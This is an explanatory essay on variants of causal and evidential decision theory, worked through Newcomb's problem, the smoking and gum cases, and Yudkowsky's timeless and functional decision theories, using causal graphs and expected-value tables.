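# Variants of causal and evidential decision theory that change the causal model or the conditional credences

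## How CDT and EDT turn a decision problem into numbers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. The standard advice is to rank acts by expected utility, which is the sum, over an act's possible outcomes, of each outcome's value to the agent (its utility) multiplied by its probability. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both rank acts this way but use different probabilities. EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act, which are the ones the agent would have after learning that it performs the act. CDT uses probabilities that depend on the act only through what it causes. In both theories, the probabilities are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief.

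CDT and EDT agree about nearly all ordinary choices. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, and philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1970s without settling them. Some theorists have responded with variants of CDT or EDT, which keep the original theory's rule but change its inputs. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at Konstanz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keep the rule of CDT and change the causal model. Spohn adds a node for the agent's decision, and Yudkowsky adds one for the output of the agent's computation. The philosopher Daniel Dohrn keeps the causal model and replaces the conditional credences with "fictive" ones. It is easiest to see what a variant changes by comparing it with CDT and EDT, worked out on a case where the two disagree.

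### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case in 1960, and Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent, forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nobody touches the boxes after that. The agent knows the whole arrangement except the forecast, and cares only about the money.

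Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the sums. For EDT, taking one box makes it 90% likely that the million is there, and taking both makes it 10% likely:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT favours one box by a wide margin. For CDT the choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, so the agent's credence that the million is there has to be the same in both calculations. Call it m:

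One box: m × $1,000,000

Two boxes: m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000 = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead of taking one for every value of m, so we can apply CDT here without knowing m. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates because it is better whether or not the million is there.

EDT also favours one box at accuracies well below 90%. With accuracy R, it does so whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. This holds when R is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin flip. Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everybody would take both boxes and that opinions would divide only when the predictor was nearly infallible. Neal thinks he was wrong about people, but either way, an EDT agent would take one box at 60%.

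Each side has an argument that its supporters find close to conclusive. One-boxers point out that most people who take one box leave with a million, while most who take two leave with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice is better. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the friend would signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice even if she doesn't exist. The chapter also relays an analogy to explain why one-boxers end up richer. There are two buttons, "blonde" and "dark", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if your hair is blonde and a thousand if it is dark. Those who press "blonde" do very well, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by copying them. The analogy depends on the assumption that the agent's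 choice has no more influence over the prediction than a button has over hair colour, which one-boxers dispute.

### Conditioning and intervening on a causal graph

A causal graph makes the disagreement precise. It is a diagram in which the nodes are variables and an arrow from one node to another means direct causal influence; following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The graph and its probabilities record what the agent believes about the situation, which may be wrong. For Newcomb's problem a common drawing, found for example in the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, has four nodes:

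```
        Disposition
         /       \
        v         v
      Act     Prediction
         \       /
          v     v
          Payoff
```

The agent's disposition to one-box or two-box influences the act and leaves traces that the predictor reads. The act and the prediction together determine the payoff. No arrow joins the act and the prediction, because neither influences the other.

The Markov condition connects the arrows to the probabilities. Under this condition, once you know the values of a variable's direct causes, called its parents, only its direct or indirect effects can give you more information about it. In the graph above, someone who already knows the agent's disposition learns nothing more about the prediction by watching the act, so the disposition "screens off" the act from the prediction. Someone who doesn't know the disposition does learn something about the prediction,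 because the act is a clue to the disposition, which is in turn a clue to the prediction.

The Markov condition also has a convenient consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives in *The Markov Condition*: the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor per variable, each being the probability of that variable given its parents. For Newcomb's problem the product is

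p(disposition) × p(act | disposition) × p(prediction | disposition) × p(payoff | act, prediction).

Suppose the disposition completely determines the act, the predictor reads the disposition correctly 90% of the time, and the agent starts out 50% confident of having the one-boxing disposition. The agent then assigns probability 0.45 to one-boxing with a correct forecast and 0.05 to one-boxing with a mistaken forecast. The corresponding probabilities for two-boxing are the same.

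To condition on an act, EDT discards every combination in which the agent does something else and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Conditional on one-boxing, the million has probability 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. This inference runs against the causal arrow, from the act back to the disposition, and then forward to the prediction. The probability of the million stays at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing whatever the agent initially believes about its own disposition, provided that it gives each act some chance.

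Intervening on an act, written do(a), is a different operation. Delete every arrow that leads into the act, set the act to the value a, and drop the act's own factor from the product. What remains is

p(disposition) × p(prediction | disposition) × p(payoff | a, prediction).

CDT does not use the act as evidence about the disposition. The million therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under either choice, and CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. For an agent 80% confident of having the one-boxing disposition, the probability is 0.74 and the values are $740,000 and $741,000, so two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more.

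Controlled trials are a familiar example of this surgery. Suppose that people who take a supplement fall ill less often because health-conscious people both take supplements and exercise. Taking the supplement is then good evidence of health. But if experimenters decide who takes it, the link to exercise disappears and so does the correlation. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in calling the shortened product the truncated factorization. He derives from it what he regards as the hallmark of CDT, that after the deletion, whatever does not depend causally on the act does not depend on it probabilistically either.

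### The medical Newcomb case

A second kind of example has the same shape and provokes a very different reaction. Suppose smoking were harmless, and the correlation between smoking and cancer came entirely from a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Should someone who enjoys smoking give it up? *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts numbers on it. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. EDT then gives

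Smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

Abstaining: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

and so, on these credences, favours abstaining. CDT uses one credence c for cancer in both lines, which yields 1 − 10c for smoking and −10c for abstaining. Smoking wins by 1, for the same reason that two boxes win by $1,000.

Abstaining looks silly to most people here. The agent would give up a pleasure to avoid bad news, without changing the gene's effects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the smoking problem as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem as among the most controversial in the field. Yet both problems have the same causal graph, with the gene in place of the disposition, smoking in place of the act, and cancer in place of the prediction.

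Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, attribute the difference in judgement to the predictor. A predictor models the agent and reasons about what the agent will do, so the forecast in some sense depends on the choice, whereas a lesion (their version of the gene) does neither. They support this with a test in which a CDT agent is offered two binding promises, one to one-box, made before the prediction, and one not to smoke, made before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first promise and decline the second, because only the promise to one-box improves the chance of the larger prize.

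The test identifies a real difference between the cases, since an early promise to one-box changes what the predictor finds, while an early promise not to smoke doesn't change whether the lesion is present. But a defender of CDT can accept this, sign the promise if it is offered, and still take both boxes if it wasn't, because the choice in Newcomb's problem comes after the prediction and the promise comes before it. A theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking must therefore distinguish the cases by something outside the four-node graph and specify how it enters the calculation.

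### One form for both rules

Both calculations fit a single formula. For each act a, take a probability distribution P_a over the possible outcomes w, and choose an act for which the sum

U(a) = Σ P_a(w) · u(a, w)

is greatest, where u(a, w) is the utility of w when the agent does a. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, states the rule in much this way and adds that the theories differ over which probability function fills the slot. For EDT, P_a(w) is p(w | a). For CDT it is p(w | do(a)).

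Causal decision theorists have also defined their P_a in other ways, for instance as the agent's credence that w would result if it did a. All the usual definitions lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The graph version is useful here because its components are explicit.

A theorist can get different results from the same formula by changing the graph from which P_a comes or by changing the conditional credences directly. Either change alone can make one theory give the other's numbers, as these four calculations for Newcomb's problem show. They assume that the predictor is 90% accurate and, where the agent's credence that the opaque box contains the million does not vary with the act, that this credence is one half.

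| Calculation | Chance of the million with one box | Chance of the million with two | Value of one box | Value of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, ordinary credences | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT, ordinary graph | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| CDT, arrow from act to prediction | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| EDT, equal credences for both acts | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

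The third line comes from a graph without the disposition node, in which an arrow runs from the act straight to the prediction and the prediction has a 90% chance of matching the act. Because the act has no parents, intervening on it deletes no arrows and conditioning on it gives no information about earlier causes, so the two give identical results. Spohn considers this graph and says that if it were adequate, nobody would dispute that one-boxing is rational. He does not believe in backward causation, but claims that the arrow can represent something else. His argument therefore depends on what the arrow represents.

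The strength of the arrow hardly matters. A full box is worth $1,000,000 and the transparent box $1,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected value if it raises the chance of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The dispute is almost entirely about whether the model may include the arrow. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, describes adding such arrows as changing the definition of causality so that some dependences that are not ordinarily causal count as causal.

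The fourth line needs no special theory when the agent already knows enough about itself. Philosophers who defend EDT against the smoking case have long argued that the gene would work by producing a desire to smoke, and that an agent can feel this desire. Once the agent has felt it, lighting a cigarette adds no evidence about the gene. The credence in cancer is then the same for both acts, so EDT permits smoking. This argument is called the "tickle defence" because the desire acts as a noticeable tickle. It assumes that the agent has good introspection and that the gene affects behaviour only through the desire.

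Neal gives a Newcomb version of this point, using a published story about a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that Cassandra left the opaque box empty. Her credence in the million is close to zero whichever act she considers, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Neal concludes that a case is a Newcomb problem only if the 90% in the EDT calculation still holds given everything the agent knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going.

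Credences should be made equal across acts only for things the act doesn't influence, such as the gene or the prediction. If smoking caused cancer, an agent who assigned cancer the same probability whether or not they smoked would be ignoring a real danger. Someone who changes EDT by equalizing credences therefore needs some view about what causes what, even if the theory contains no causal graph.

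In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek came close to saying that CDT and EDT are the same theory. They argued that much of the dispute depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring the event about. Both camps could then maximise the same conditional expected utility and disagree only about whether a choice counts as an intervention.

Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, finds two gaps in this proposal. First, when the agent has evidence about something downstream of its act, the act can become informative about other causes of the same effect. Second, the agent may be unsure which causal hypothesis is true. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives a numerical example of the second gap. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On one, an intervention to smoke has probability 0.9 and so does cancer; on the other,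 both have probability 0.1. Under each hypothesis, the intervention and cancer are independent. The agent's overall credence in cancer is 0.5, but it rises to 0.82 conditional on the intervention, because the intervention is evidence for the hypothesis on which cancer is likely. An agent that refrained from intervening for that reason would be acting on a spurious correlation, which CDT was meant to prevent.

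The remedy is to keep the agent's credences in the hypotheses constant while calculating. Writing K for a causal hypothesis,

P_a(w) = Σ Cr(K) · p_K(w | do(a)),

with Cr(K) the agent's credence in K before it supposes any act. The post goes on to argue that interventions are then superfluous. In Newcomb's problem one can let the hypotheses be "the million is there" and "the box is empty", weight them by unconditional credences, and get two-boxing with ordinary conditioning inside each. That is essentially the older form of CDT due to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The argument is a good one against treating do(a) as an event that might or might not happen to the agent, and for the arithmetic it makes no difference here, since deleting an arrow is a well-defined operation even in a graph where the disposition settles the act. It does add to the duties of anyone who redraws graphs, though, because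 an agent may be unsure which of several drawings is right.

A formula that so many theories can share raises a more general worry. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) observes that the difference between EDT and CDT vanishes if nothing restricts how their followers justify the probabilities they use. The table supports this. A variant therefore needs instructions for drawing its graph or choosing its credences that someone could follow without knowing which answer the variant's author prefers, because "CDT with a different graph" is otherwise compatible with any choice.

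### Rivals that change the rule

Some well-known alternatives to CDT and EDT are not variants in this sense, because they change what the agent does with the probabilities. The main example is ratificationism, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still endorse it after deciding on it. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the decision screens off the act from the prediction. An agent who has decided to take one box is 90% confident of the million. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so the agent no longer endorses taking one. For an agent who has decided to take both, taking both is worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $100,000. This agent has no reason to switch, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

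CDT gives that answer too, but the rules are not equivalent. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a choice of one box from three, red, green or transparent, where a very good predictor has again set the contents in advance:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

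An agent who thinks the three predictions equally likely and applies CDT once will choose red, which has an expected payoff of £103.33, compared with £100 for each of the others. But once the agent decides on red, they should expect that the predictor foresaw this, which makes green better. If they then decide on green, the transparent box becomes better. If the agent treats the predictor as certain to be right, the transparent box is the only choice they would have no reason to change. To reach that verdict, ratificationism needs a separate set of probabilities for each pairing of a decision with an act, plus a test that an act can pass or fail. A single distribution P_a for each act and a single ranking by U(a) are not enough.

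Kment's own proposal falls outside the variants for another reason. A variant applies either CDT's or EDT's original rule, unchanged, to a new graph or new credences. Kment's proposal fits the common formula but combines the two rules. It uses EDT on the assumption that facts beyond the agent's influence already determine the act, uses CDT on the assumption that they do not, and averages the two results, weighted by the agent's credence in each assumption.

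## Adding a node for the agent's computation: Yudkowsky's variant

Yudkowsky's variant of CDT, timeless decision theory (TDT), adds a node for the output of the agent's computation. He later developed its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), with Nate Soares. The argument for the extra node starts with arithmetic and only later turns to choice.

### Two calculators and one answer

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that will both compute 678 × 987 at the same moment. You have inspected them transistor by transistor and are satisfied that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. For each calculator, your credence that it will show 669,186 is then one half, but you are practically certain that both will show the same number.

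An ordinary causal graph cannot represent these credences. Each display has one parent, the physical state of its own calculator, and you know both states completely. Neither display affects the other, because no signal could cross the distance in time. The displays are therefore independent by the Markov condition. The graph gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both show 669,186, when it should be 0.5, and a probability of 0.5 that they disagree, when it should be close to zero.

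Yudkowsky uses bets to show that this is a mistake. One ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168. Under independent credences it is worth $25, but a sensible person wouldn't pay ten cents for it. Another ticket pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168. It is nearly certain to win, so it is well worth $2, but under independent credences it is worth only about $1.58.

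If two sealed envelopes contain copies of one letter, their contents are correlated until you read the letter. After that, you can learn nothing more about one envelope's contents from the other's. With the calculators, however, you already know all the relevant physical facts, but you haven't worked out one of their consequences. An agent that saw all the consequences of its beliefs at once would never be in this position and would have no use for the node that Yudkowsky adds.

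The new node stands for the answer to 678 × 987 and has arrows to both displays. One display is evidence about the answer, and the answer is evidence about the other display, so the Markov condition holds again. The node also accounts for noise, as an ordinary cause would. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky considers three slightly unreliable calculators working on 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat the readings as three pieces of evidence about a single hidden value. For Yudkowsky, the arrows represent how uncertainty about a computation spreads to uncertainty about physical things, not a physical effect of numbers on electrons.

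He also distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output varies with its inputs. A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, such as 678 × 987, so it has the same output wherever anyone runs it.

### The procedure

An agent that decides by a fixed procedure is like one of the calculators. It may know its own code but not what it will choose, because it has not finished running the code. TDT prescribes the following for such an agent:

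1. Draw the physical causal graph of the situation, including whatever shaped the agent and whatever has copied or studied it.
2. Add a logical node for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to every physical thing that depends on that output.
3. Condition on the known starting state of the computation, meaning the code, beliefs and preferences with which it begins.
4. For each available act a, intervene on the logical node to set it to a.
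5. Calculate the expected utility of each act and output the best one.

The probabilities in the common formula for expected utility are P_a(w) = p(w | s, do(L = a)), where L is the logical node and s is the starting state.

The third step removes the influence of anything that affects the choice only by shaping the agent beforehand. The fourth prevents a fallacy that Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, described in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's reply, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, reproduces the example. An agent knows that act 7 is worth 7 and is now considering act 6, which is worth 6. It reasons that it always picks the best act, so if it were to pick act 6, act 6 would have to be worth at least 7. This conclusion is false, although the inference is valid. Intervening blocks the inference because the agent no longer reasons backwards from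 the supposed output to the values that would have produced it.

The procedure requires the computation to contain a model of itself, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the model only needs a name for the output, not its value. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

### Newcomb's problem comes out as one box

Yudkowsky's cleanest version of Newcomb's problem has an agent, Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. Just after 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him, put the copy through the choice, and fill the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses. If we leave out Andy's state at 7 a.m., which is known, the graph is:

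```
      Output of Andy's computation
           /              \
          v                v
     Andy's act       Copy's act
          |                |
          |                v
          |           Opaque box
           \              /
            v            v
                Payoff
```

Setting the logical node to "one box" makes the copy take one box, so the opaque box is full and Andy gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "both" leaves the opaque box empty, and he gets $1,000. For a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the logical node to the prediction and gives them a 90% chance of matching. The expected values are then $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Plain CDT gives the same values if an arrow runs from the act back in time to the prediction, but Yudkowsky's model doesn't need a backwards arrow.

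A defender of CDT could accept everything about the calculators, draw the same graph, and still take both boxes. They would intervene on Andy's physical act, which cuts the arrow from the logical node to the act, so two-boxing still comes out $1,000 ahead. Yudkowsky says that using his diagrams does not commit anyone to TDT. The calculators show that an accurate graph needs the logical node, but he needs a separate argument that the agent should treat that node as the thing it sets, and he offers several.

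One of Yudkowsky's objections is that the CDT calculation involves a contradiction. It includes a case in which Andy takes one box while a copy running the same computation takes both, which Yudkowsky compares to 678 × 987 having different answers in different places. TDT also considers outputs that the computation doesn't produce, but the agent doesn't know which those are while deliberating. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, disputes the charge in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine your decision function choosing one box too. With an exact copy, this means something went wrong, either in the copy or in Andy just before he chose. Such a malfunction is improbable but not contradictory, so I think the charge fails as Yudkowsky states it.

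Yudkowsky's other argument is about testing. Suppose the predictor has filled the box on 63 of 100 occasions, and a CDT agent uses 63% as its credence in the million. The agent is offered a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 at five-for-one that the box is full. It calculates an expected gain of 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But an agent that presses this button takes both boxes, so the box is almost certainly empty and the agent almost certainly loses its $100. Yudkowsky concedes that a CDT agent that can foresee its own choice will avoid the bet. He also describes a test that the causal theorist can use. If an outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the one-box button for a committed two-boxer, the box will be empty, as CDT predicts. Each test depends on a different idea of what it means to do something else, and Yudkowsky accepts that no observation can settle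 what would have followed from a decision nobody made.

### The gum problem comes out as chewing

For the medical case, Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum, because readers know that smoking really does cause cancer and this interferes with their reasoning. In his story, a gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. The death rates are:

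| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

To apply EDT, we need the gene's frequency among chewers and abstainers, which the paper doesn't give. (It does give overall death rates of 90% and 10%, but no mixture of the rates in the table produces them.) Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene. The chance of death is then

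Chewing: 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

Abstaining: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

and EDT favours abstaining. In TDT the agent has one credence g that it carries the gene, and uses it in both lines:

Chewing: 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g)

Abstaining: 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g)

Chewing lowers the risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between 3 and 10 percentage points. At g = 0.5, the risk is 48.5% with chewing and 55% without.

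These are also CDT's figures. In TDT the credence about the gene stays fixed while the credence about the million changes, because only the box is downstream of the logical node. The predictor ran or modelled the agent's computation. The gene may have influenced which computation the agent runs, but it does not depend on that computation's output. TDT therefore separates two problems that have the same four-node graph.

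Yudkowsky works this out for a population in which people without the gene follow a simple form of EDT and avoid gum, while carriers follow a different procedure, X. The gene determines which procedure a person follows but doesn't affect the output of either. If we intervene on X and set its output to "avoid gum", every carrier stops chewing but still has the gene, and the carriers' death rate rises from 89% to 99%. Abstaining is also no longer evidence that a person lacks the gene, since everyone now abstains.

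Conditioning on the starting state often fixes g before the agent compares any acts. If the gene works by creating a taste for gum, an agent that can inspect its own preferences already knows whether it has the gene, as in the tickle defence. A commenter on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* objected that the gene might only strengthen a desire that everybody has, so introspection would not reveal who has the gene. In that case g is uncertain, but it is still the same in both lines, so the recommendation doesn't change.

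The correlation in this example holds only because Yudkowsky stipulates a population whose members decide in different ways. If everyone reasoned causally and had read the research, everyone would chew, and chewing would not be evidence of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares later described the smoking version as "badly confused" and recommended that philosophers abandon it.

### What functional decision theory changed

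FDT keeps the intervention on a logical node and gives a more general account of the arrows that leave it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent as implementing a mathematical function that takes beliefs and observations and returns an act. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say both systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her notes depend on the calculation both causally and subjunctively. Coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

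Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function when it has observed x, and V for the utility of the result. FDT chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(F(x) = a)).

In FDT, the observation x appears only in the name of the node, so an agent that sees something different intervenes on a different node and doesn't condition on the observation. A CDT agent conditions its whole model on what it sees. A TDT agent conditions on the starting state and recomputes whatever depends on the output, even things it already knows.

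The effect is most striking when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it there. Suppose also that the agent takes both boxes whenever it sees that the million is missing. An FDT agent looking at the million compares these two values:

F(full) = one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

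F(full) = both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind, though it can see that taking the money would cost nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. Here FDT resembles theories on which the agent chooses a policy for all possible observations in advance.

FDT also covers a case that Yudkowsky had placed outside TDT, in which agents can't observe their own preferences. In the smoking problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion gives people a utility function that values smoking, and that people without the lesion have a different one. There are then two decision functions, each with its own logical node, and the lesion determines which one controls the agent's action. If smoking is worth $1,000 to those who like it, and the agent's credence in having the lesion is p, setting the smoker's function to "smoke" has an expected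 gain of p × $1,000. The chance of cancer is the same either way, so the function outputs "smoke" for any p above zero.

### The same theory with mechanism variables

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, restate FDT in a graph that has two layers. Every ordinary variable gets an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, here called R. In Newcomb's problem R has an arrow to D and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases her forecast on how the agent decides. Writing U for utility, the three theories become

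EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

The first two work as they did on the four-node graph, with R in place of the disposition. Intervening on R changes both the act and the prediction.

This notation separates two features that FDT combines. An FDT agent selects a rule without conditioning on its observations, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness, and it also interprets the arrows as logical. In both versions of Newcomb's problem, selecting a rule is enough for one-boxing, even if every arrow is physical. The logical interpretation matters when two agents run the same source code and neither has examined the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Changing the compiled program in one machine doesn't affect the other machine, but changing what the source code compiles to would affect both.

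If that is right, the logical node is less necessary in Newcomb's problem than the calculator example suggests, because an ordinary physical arrow from the agent's rule to the prediction would be enough. But the agent's rule was in place before the prediction, and a two-boxer will say that it is too late to change it. In Yudkowsky's version, we don't have to say that the agent alters the past, but the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible.

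### What else would be different?

For a given input, a decision function has only one logically possible output. To evaluate the alternatives, an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if the function had a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 678 × 987 were 669,168. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Some consequences seem obvious, such as that every working copy of the program would also give the different output. But the actual output follows from the code and the rules of arithmetic, so the supposition requires giving up some part of the code or the arithmetic, and there is no agreed method for choosing which part.

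Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical statement and returns the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the statement is true. They couldn't define one, so their formula takes the graph of logical dependences as an input, and they call finding that graph perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Plain CDT also takes a causal graph as an input, but Pearl explains how to infer one from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues point out that you could learn what CDT requires by randomly assigning acts to agents like yourself and recording the results, and what EDT requires by only watching such agents. They know of no such procedure for FDT, even in principle. You can rewrite a program and see what happens, but you are then running a different computation.

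Schwarz argues that the problem may be fatal. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that reasoning, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty but would also contain a million dollars and a round square. A further objection is that the resulting credences violate the probability calculus. The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while it supposes the false output, and those axioms entail that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT inherits a theorem of James Joyce's that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preferences and beliefs, but Schwarz points out that this theorem requires coherent probabilities.

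Yudkowsky and Soares had answered part of this in advance. They regard the difficulty as technical, since people reason quite well about mathematical claims that may turn out to be false. They add that an FDT agent needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change, and never needs a general theory of impossible suppositions. Using a graph also avoids some of the incoherence, because intervening on a node in a finite graph always yields proper probabilities for the variables in that graph. A contradiction arises only if the graph also includes the axioms and the steps that lead from them to the output. The agent can avoid it by leaving those out, but then somebody has to decide which mathematical facts go into the graph, and the recommendation may depend on that decision.

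Schwarz gives an example. Suppose FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another, and the agent considers what would happen if it recommended A in the first. If the recommendation in the second problem might then change too, A could come out best because of the advantages of a different act in the second problem. A graph with separate, unconnected nodes for the two problems avoids this. But the same theory produces both recommendations, so it isn't obvious that one could change without the other.

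### Predictors that run similar code

The difficulty becomes practical as soon as the predictor's program differs from the agent's. When the two programs provably give the same output, Yudkowsky represents them with one logical node. For example, a predictor might skip the parts of Andy's reasoning that never affect his choice, much as the young Gauss could sum the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. When the programs only probably agree, as with the 90% predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubts that causal graphs are the right tool for relations between mathematical statements.

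Suppose the predictor has an old version of the agent's program on file, runs it, and fills the box accordingly. The versions agree 90% of the time, and the agent starts out evenly divided about its own output. The agent could draw an arrow from its own output to the old version's. Or it could draw a third node above both, for the reasoning that the versions share, which the current version always follows and the old version follows 90% of the time. The results are:

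| Graph and point of intervention | Chance of the million with one box | Chance of the million with two | Value of one box | Value of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from agent's output to old version's; intervene on agent's output | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Shared node above both; intervene on agent's output | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Shared node above both; intervene on shared node | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

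Both graphs imply the same credences about what the two programs will do, so no one could tell which graph is right by watching them run. But whether the agent takes one box or two depends on the graph and on which node counts as the agent's own.

Yudkowsky justifies the direction of his arrow on the grounds that changing a parameter in Andy's program would change the predictor's simulation to match, while changing the simulation would not change Andy. This works for a predictor who studies the current program, but not for the one with the old version on file, because changing the current program would not change the old one. In that case, the test gives no reason to draw an arrow in either direction.

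Differences in input raise the same question. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who simulates Andy in a million rooms with walls of every colour but green, finds that 999 in 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, and predicts the same for the real Andy, whose room is green. By Yudkowsky's definition, each room has a different computation because the inputs differ. He treats the computations as practically the same because wall colour gives nobody a reason to choose either way. That is sensible, but it requires judging which inputs matter, and the theory has no rule for doing so. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists "uncertainly correlated" computations among the gaps in TDT.

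### Who else runs the agent's computation?

Drescher asked whether TDT just assumes its favoured answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that a change in one instance of the computation changes all the others. Yudkowsky replied with the calculator example. If the agent's act and the prediction remain correlated after the agent has inspected its own code and the predictor's, a graph that satisfies the Markov condition must contain a further common ancestor, and the output of the computation is the natural candidate. For exact copies, this is a good answer to the charge that Yudkowsky invented the link. But it doesn't show that the agent should intervene on the common ancestor, and it doesn't settle what that ancestor is for inexact copies.

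Drescher called the theory more promising than any other he knew of, including his own. His remaining doubt was about identifying himself with an abstract procedure. If he and Yudkowsky played a one-off game against each other, they might reason in the same way, but each would want points for himself, so the procedure they shared would have to leave out their names. Drescher preferred to start from his own physical act and ask what else would be true, in TDT's sense, if he performed it. He thought this formulation was equivalent to Yudkowsky's. It avoids having to think of oneself as an abstraction, but an agent that uses it must still know which other people's choices are linked to its own.

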